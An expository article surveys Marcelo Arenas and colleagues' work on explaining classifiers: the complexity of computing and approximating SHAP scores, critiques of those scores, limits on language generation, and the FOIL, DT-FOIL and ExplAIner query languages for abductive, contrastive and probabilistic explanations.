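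Multiplying at the "and" gates is correct only if the features are statistically independent. The theorem assumes they are, though it allows each feature to have any probability. Real applicants with high incomes probably have good credit histories more often than others do. For such data, the algorithm gives exact scores for a simplified population in which income and credit history are independent.

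Decision trees are a special case of these circuits, because an input follows only one path through a tree. Other circuits can be far smaller than trees. To determine whether the number of "yes" features is even, a tree for 20 features needs more than a million leaves, while a deterministic and decomposable circuit grows only in proportion to the number of features. Subercaseaux uses this problem, which a small neural network can solve, to argue that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The circuit is a partial counterexample, since it is small and always right, and its SHAP scores are quick to compute. But when all inputs are equally likely, those scores all have the same size, so a user learns very little from them.

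At about the same time, Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which states that computing SHAP scores is essentially as hard as computing a model's average output. It covers the main positive result of Arenas and colleagues, though by a less direct method. Arenas and Van den Broeck have since written papers together. In 2023, Bertossi and a co-author used the direct algorithm of Arenas and colleagues to explain binary neural networks, after converting the networks into suitable circuits.

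### Where exact and approximate scores fail

No fast conversion can work for every model, because SHAP scores give away a count that is hard to obtain. Arenas and colleagues show that when all inputs are equally likely,

number of accepted inputs = 2ⁿ · (verdict − sum of the scores),

where the verdict is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. In the loan example this is 16 · (1 − 5/8) = 6. Anyone who can compute the scores can therefore count the inputs that the model accepts, and for circuits in general this is as hard as counting the three-colourings of a map.

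Neither property of the circuits is enough on its own. Replacing every "x and y" with "not (not x or not y)" leaves a circuit with no "and" gates. Such a circuit is trivially decomposable, yet it can represent any model. Removing the "or" gates in the same way makes a circuit trivially deterministic.

Approximation often helps when exact counting is too hard, as it did with automata. It also helps with DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conditions joined by "or", such as "I and C, or I and H and D, or C and H and D" for the loan model. Counting exactly how many inputs such a formula accepts is intractable, though there has been an efficient way to approximate the count since 1989. But Arenas and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can approximate the SHAP scores of DNF formulas to within a fixed percentage, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in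 NP.

The basic proof starts with any DNF formula and adds a new feature x that guarantees acceptance by itself. For an input that has x, the score of x is zero exactly when the original formula already accepted everything, because otherwise learning x would sometimes change the probability of acceptance. An estimate within 10 per cent of zero must be zero, so the approximation would determine whether the formula accepts every input, which is a coNP-complete problem.

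A much longer proof covers formulas with no "not" and at most two features in each alternative. The features stand for people, and the formula accepts any group that contains two strangers, so it rejects only groups in which everybody knows everybody else. The score of an added feature depends on how many of these rejected groups there are. After some magnification, a good estimate of that score would distinguish networks with a large group of mutual acquaintances from those whose largest such group is at most a third of that size. Making this distinction is NP-hard.

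Ranking features by score is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always determine which of two features has the lower score for DNF formulas without "not", a class that includes the loan model. A bank whose model uses many features therefore could not count on an efficient way even to rank them.

These are worst-case results, and the ones on approximation concern percentage error. If an error of 0.01 in either direction is acceptable, one can estimate the scores by revealing the features in many random orders and averaging the changes. This finds the large scores but cannot distinguish a very small score from zero.

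### The objection that the scores mislead

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise a more basic problem, which would remain even if the scores were easy to compute. They compare SHAP scores with abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of an input's feature values that guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They object that an irrelevant feature can have a larger score in absolute value than a relevant one.

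The loan model, for example, rejects an applicant who has sufficient income but none of the other three features. Lacking both collateral and a good credit history guarantees rejection, and so does lacking collateral and having high debt. Income is in neither combination, so it is irrelevant.

| Feature | Applicant has it | Relevant to the rejection | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | no | yes | −35/96 |
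| Income | yes | no | 13/96 |
| Credit history | no | yes | −7/96 |
| Low debt | no | yes | −7/96 |

The plus sign correctly shows that income counted in the applicant's favour. But if the bank listed the most important factors in the rejection by size, the applicant's good income would come second.

The sign doesn't help when a relevant feature scores zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, a 2023 follow-up, proves that for every odd number of features from three upwards, this happens with some Boolean function. It also shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero scores with any number of features from three upwards. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), in the same series, names Bertossi among the colleagues whose discussions helped to motivate it.

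The critics have since narrowed their objection to the function φ, which *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames instead of the Shapley value. The paper lists the work of Arenas and his co-authors among those that use this φ. Other choices of φ avoid the problem. Suppose φ(S) is 1 if the values in S force the verdict, and 0 otherwise. The rejected applicant's scores are then 2/3 for collateral, 1/6 each for credit history and debt, and zero for income. These scores show what forced the decision, while the usual ones show how each fact shifts the odds. The objection is strong against anyone who presents the usual scores as showing what forced the decision. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva warn that the usual scores can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions.

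Arenas accepts that there is a problem. In his keynote paper, he cites Huang and Marques-Silva among the evidence that scores with a good theoretical reputation can behave unexpectedly. In 2026 he and Ricardo Rodriguez-Reveco, a former master's student who had tested algorithms for approximate counting, wrote a workshop paper on the "SHAP–Relevancy Gap". They took it to BFA 2026, a meeting on Boolean functions in Norway whose *Accepted Abstracts* (2026) include many on the functions used in ciphers. This put the mismatch, as a question about Boolean functions in general, before specialists who had studied them for other reasons.

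### Generating language from examples

Arenas has also begun to work on learning itself, starting from a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). An adversary picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. After each example, an agent must produce a new string that belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list of candidates, some agent eventually stops making mistakes. Earlier work had shown that identifying the language from such examples is often impossible, so generation is the easier task.

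The theorem guarantees eventual success but doesn't limit how many examples it takes. Arenas, Barceló, Luis Cofré and Alexander Kozachinskiy studied that number in *Language Generation* (2025), which the machine-learning conference ICML selected as a spotlight paper in 2026. They found that it can be enormous even for regular languages, the ones that finite automata recognise, and for context-free languages, whose grammars can nest phrases inside one another.

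Two candidate languages are enough to show why. Suppose one contains all strings of 30 binary digits and every longer string of 0s, and the other contains the same 30-digit strings and every longer string of 1s. A small automaton can describe each language. If the adversary begins with the shared strings, the agent can safely offer other shared strings until they run out, after more than a billion examples. It must then guess whether to offer a longer string of 0s or of 1s, and the guess is wrong for one of the two languages. With context-free grammars, a finite overlap between two languages can be larger than any computable function of the grammars' size, so no general formula can give a sufficient number of examples in advance.

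## Treating an explanation as a database query

Researchers have proposed many notions of explanation, including SHAP scores and abductive explanations. In his 2024 keynote, Arenas argued that researchers should give users a language for stating the explanation they want, instead of adding new notions one at a time.

### The argument for a language

Arenas argues that no single kind of explanation is enough. An approved loan applicant may want to know what led to the approval, a rejected one what to change, and an auditor whether gender ever affects a decision. He also argues that users need to combine these kinds of explanation. The auditor might look for a reason that two approved applicants share, or for one that applies to only one of them. Query languages meet a similar need in databases, and Arenas concludes that explainability should have one too.

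The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a software library with a separate program for each notion would also give users a choice. But such a library would handle combinations poorly. To find a reason shared by two decisions, it might have to list every explanation of each and compare the lists, and one decision can have exponentially many explanations. In a query language, the user states the combination and the system can search for it directly.

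Arenas wants the language to have a simple syntax, cover the common notions of explanation, and let users explore and combine explanations. He also requires that a single fixed query define each notion for every model, whatever its size or type. Because the query is fixed, data complexity is the right measure of how hard the query is to evaluate, with the model treated as the data.

He would accept a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver rather than insist on polynomial time, since some explanations are intractable even for decision trees. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. That problem is as hard as any in NP, but modern solvers are fast on many formulas that arise in practice. He would apply the limit both to checking a proposed explanation and to finding one.

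### FOIL

Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, proposed first-order interpretability logic (FOIL) as a basis for languages for interpreting models. FOIL treats a classifier as a database of inputs, including partial inputs, in which one or more features have the unknown value ⊥. With the loan features in the order income (I), credit history (H), low debt (D) and collateral (C), the partial input (1, ⊥, ⊥, 1) stands for everyone who has sufficient income and collateral. The four features give 3⁴ = 81 inputs, of which 16 are complete.

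FOIL is first-order logic with two predicates. Pos(x) means that x is complete and the classifier accepts it. The relation x ⊆ y means that y has every known value of x and possibly more, so x is less informative than y or the same. The strict version, x ⊂ y, rules out the case where they are the same. To find out whether the bank ever lends to people without collateral, a user can write

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0) ⊆ x).

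The answer is yes, because the model approves applicants who have the other three features.

This database defines what the formulas mean, but nobody builds it, because with 30 features it would contain about 200 trillion inputs. A program has to find the answers from the model itself.

An abductive explanation takes two formulas. Full(x) says that x has no unknown values, which FOIL can express by saying that nothing is more informative than x. Then

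Forces(x, y) = y ⊆ x ∧ Full(x) ∧ ¬∃z (Full(z) ∧ y ⊆ z ∧ ¬(Pos(z) ↔ Pos(x)))

reads "x is a complete input, y keeps some of its values, and no complete input with those values gets a different verdict". The explanation must also be minimal:

Abductive(x, y) = Forces(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬Forces(x, z)).

The feature values in y determine the verdict on x, and nothing less informative than y does. For the applicant with all four features, three sets meet this condition: {I, C}, {I, H, D} and {H, D, C}.

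A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values one could change to reverse the verdict. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, define it through the values that stay fixed. Let Open(x, y) say that x is complete, y keeps some of its values, and at least one way of completing y reverses the verdict. Then

Contrastive(x, y) = Open(x, y) ∧ ∀z (y ⊂ z → ¬Open(x, z)).

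Here y is as informative as possible, so it leaves a minimal set of features free to change. For the same applicant, (⊥, ⊥, 1, 1) satisfies the formula. The bank would reject the application if both income and a good credit history were missing, but not if only one were. Leaving any other pair of features free also works, except credit history and low debt, because income and collateral are enough to secure the loan.

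Once these formulas exist, users can build on them. Arenas compares the applicant who has everything with one who differs only in having high debt:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which abductive explanation do both approvals share? | {I, C} |
| Which explain the first approval but not the second? | {I, H, D} and {H, D, C} |
| Does lacking both income and collateral force rejection for everyone? | Yes |
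| Is there a feature that every approved applicant must have? | No |

### What FOIL cannot do

The smallest abductive explanation for this applicant is {I, C}, which has two features instead of three. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues proved in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) that no FOIL formula defines "smallest abductive explanation", even if every model is a decision tree.

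The proof uses trees whose features form two blocks. A tree accepts an input if every feature in the first block is "yes", or every feature in the second. An input with "yes" everywhere therefore has two abductive explanations, one for each block. Both are the smallest possible if the blocks are equally long, but only the first is if the second block has one more feature. A formula with a fixed depth of nested quantifiers cannot distinguish a long enough block from one that is a single feature longer. It therefore gives the same result for the second block in both cases, which is wrong in one of them.

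For four features, one could define "smallest" by listing the possible sizes case by case. But the formula would grow with the number of features, which breaks the rule that each notion must have one fixed query.

FOIL queries can also be too hard to evaluate. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether there is a solution that passes a quick check. One level up, it means deciding whether there is a choice such that the check succeeds for every reply. Each further level adds one more choice or reply, and together the levels form the polynomial hierarchy. For every level, some fixed FOIL query is at least as hard to evaluate on decision trees as every problem in that level. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns filling in groups of features, one trying to get the input accepted and the other trying to get it rejected. A longer game needs a longer formula, but the formula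 doesn't grow with the tree. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver is enough for the harder queries.

The result also holds for any kind of model that a decision tree can be quickly converted into, including general Boolean circuits. It does not cover certain narrow decision diagrams, which test all the features in the same order and have a bounded number of nodes for each feature. In 2021, Arenas and colleagues showed that every fixed FOIL query takes polynomial time on these diagrams.

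Many simple queries are fast on trees as well. The 2021 prototype handled queries that use only "there exists" or only "for every". The researchers ran 60 random queries on 24 trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves, using a personal computer with 2 GB of memory. The average time was 0.21 seconds, and no query took more than 2.5 seconds. They also wrote an easier-to-use syntax and tried 20 handwritten queries on trees trained on student performance data. These trees had up to 400 leaves, and the queries took less than a second.

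### A language for decision trees

The decision-tree language, which appeared at a conference in 2024, adds a relation x ≼ y, meaning that y has at least as many known values as x. Its strict version, ≺, turns the abductive formula into a definition of the smallest explanation:

Smallest(x, y) = Forces(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬Forces(x, z)).

The new relation does not reduce the computation required, so Arenas and colleagues also restricted the quantifiers. In DT-FOIL, the basic version, "for every" and "there exists" range only over the nodes of the tree. Each node corresponds to a partial input, which consists of the answers on the path to that node. A tree with 1,000 nodes therefore gives 1,000 cases to check, however many inputs are possible. To test whether some values guarantee approval, a program checks that every leaf that can still be reached with those values accepts.

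Every fixed DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time, but the language's restriction on quantifiers prevents it from defining the smallest explanation unless P = NP, because checking that an explanation is the smallest is coNP-complete for decision trees. The researchers therefore allowed unrestricted quantifiers again, provided that "there exists" and "for every" do not alternate. A proposed explanation can then be checked with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver.

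Finding an explanation can still be harder than checking one. The researchers added an operator for finding explanations, which returns a minimal one under an order the user chooses. The program calls the solver to get any explanation, then calls it again for a better one, and stops when there is none. In the loan example, it might start with all four features, then get {I, H, D} and then {I, C}. A fourth call would show that no smaller explanation exists. For any order the language can define, the number of improvements is at most polynomial in the number of features.

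Users can choose an order that ignores a feature, such as gender, when comparing explanations. They can also exclude an explanation they have already seen and ask for another.

The implementation works with any standard SAT solver and takes seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. It handles all the queries in the paper but not the whole language. In theory, a program can evaluate every formula built from ⊆ and ≼ in polynomial time, but the general algorithm is too slow to use, so the programmers encoded the common formulas by hand.

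They illustrated the queries on 500-leaf trees that classify 784-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 changed its classification. For a tree trained to recognise the digit 1, the pixels around the centre were enough to determine every classification, so one could crop the borders.

### ExplAIner

Ranging over nodes makes sense only if the model is a tree. In a 2025 talk, *From Explanations to Queries*, Arenas presented an intermediate version without this limitation. *ExplAIner*, which followed in July 2026, replaces Pos with two predicates, AllPos and AllNeg, which hold when the known values force acceptance and rejection, respectively. It must be possible to evaluate both in polynomial time, as it is for decision trees and for the deterministic and decomposable circuits on which Arenas and his co-authors had computed SHAP scores.

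ExplAIner has three layers. The bottom layer contains the formulas that use only ⊆ and ≼, which don't depend on the model. These formulas are tractable because the answer depends only on a few counts. Take x = (1, ⊥, 0, 0) and y = (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥). Pairing their values feature by feature gives (1, 1) once, (⊥, 1) once and (0, ⊥) twice. The pair (0, ⊥) makes x ⊆ y false, because x has a value where y has none. Testing x ≼ y only requires comparing how often ⊥ occurs in each. Two partial inputs can produce only nine kinds of pair, however many features there are. Any formula about them therefore becomes a statement about adding and comparing nine whole numbers, and logicians have long had a method for removing the quantifiers from such statements.

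The middle layer adds AllPos, AllNeg and quantifiers. "There exists" may range over all partial inputs, but "for every" may range only over single feature values, two per feature. Queries in this layer are in NP. The top layer combines these queries with "and", "or" and "not", and evaluating any fixed query takes at most a fixed number of SAT calls. Arenas and colleagues show that the language covers abductive and contrastive explanations, their smallest versions, and the relevant features that critics of SHAP scores insist on.

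As with trees, some queries are easy to check but hard to answer. A companion language, OPT-FOIL, finds minimal explanations with a polynomial number of SAT calls. These results are theoretical, and the published timings are for the earlier languages.

### Explanations that usually hold

An abductive explanation can be long because it must guarantee the verdict in every possible completion, while a probabilistic explanation only has to give that verdict in a chosen share of them. For the applicant with all four features, a good credit history and low debt lead to approval in three of the four completions, failing only when income and collateral are both missing. {H, D} is therefore a probabilistic explanation at a threshold of 75 per cent, but not an abductive one.

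Marques-Silva (2022) shows in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that this share can be computed in polynomial time for a decision tree and a given set of features. But Arenas, Barceló, Miguel Romero Orth and Bernardo Subercaseaux proved in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest set that reaches the threshold, unless P = NP. The same holds for finding a set from which no features can be removed without falling below the threshold, although the equivalent task is easy for ordinary abductive explanations.

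The difference arises because extra information can lower a probability. An ordinary search drops features one at a time and keeps each one that is needed to force the verdict. This works because if a set of values doesn't force the verdict, no subset of it does. But for the applicant whom the bank rejects despite a sufficient income, the chance of rejection is 5/8 when nothing is known and 3/8 when only the income is known. At a threshold of 5/8, the empty set qualifies and {I} does not, so a search that drops one feature at a time can stop too early.

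Explanations are easier to find for linear models, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. In 2025 Subercaseaux, Arenas and Kuldeep Meel showed that small probabilistic explanations of these models can be found efficiently if the required probability is allowed to shift slightly. The best explanation of a given size consists of the features that contribute most to the model's decision, and random sampling can estimate how often fixing those features produces the same decision.

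### Large models and real users

All these experiments used small models, while large neural networks have billions of parameters. Being limited to yes/no features is a smaller problem, at least for trees. If a tree tests only whether age is at most 16 or at most 24, and a query mentions 18, four age ranges are enough to represent every case exactly. The 2021 prototype already used such ranges. A neural network may respond to any small difference in age, so it has no such short list of ranges.

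The negative results also apply to neural networks, because a program can quickly convert a decision tree into a network that gives the same outputs. The positive results generally do not apply, because they depend on a fast way to check whether a given set of input values guarantees acceptance, and no such method exists for neural networks in general unless P = NP.

Arenas and his co-authors reply that what a query means is separate from how hard it is to answer. FOIL's definitions apply to any yes/no classifier, and researchers can look for other kinds of model on which its queries are tractable. This is a fair defence of the language, but it doesn't provide a method for large networks. The sample session in the 2021 paper loads a file called "mlp.np", apparently a neural network, though the prototype worked on trees. Arenas and his colleagues left open whether a logical language can work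 with such models in practice without giving up provable correctness.

Even a correct answer may not help the person who receives it. An abductive explanation must hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. For the digit images, these include random noise, so an explanation may need some pixels only to rule out noise. For an image of a 1, the solver returned a set of pixels. The researchers interpreted the set as a slanted white stripe surrounded by black, which they said was "arguably" what the tree had learned.

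Guarantees are more obviously useful to an auditor. With a FOIL query, an auditor can check whether any two possible applicants who differ only in gender get different verdicts. If the answer is no, it holds for every possible applicant. But the bank could still discriminate through a postcode closely linked to ethnicity, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that the query misses many forms of bias.

The smallest change may not be the most useful one for the rejected applicant with a sufficient income. She could offer collateral, or she could improve her credit history and reduce her debt. Offering collateral changes fewer features, but she may have none to offer. A different ranking could put the second option first, if someone knows her circumstances and can write the query.

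The published experiments measure running time, not whether people understand the answers or make better decisions with them. Arenas asks how to present an explanation, how much detail different users need, and how to prove to them that it is trustworthy. He suggests borrowing from research on data provenance, which traces an answer back to the data behind it. He also wants to allow for realistic probabilities, since treating all completions as equally likely gives an improbable applicant as much weight as a typical one. *ExplAIner* also lists models with more than two verdicts and ways of ranking several explanations as future work.
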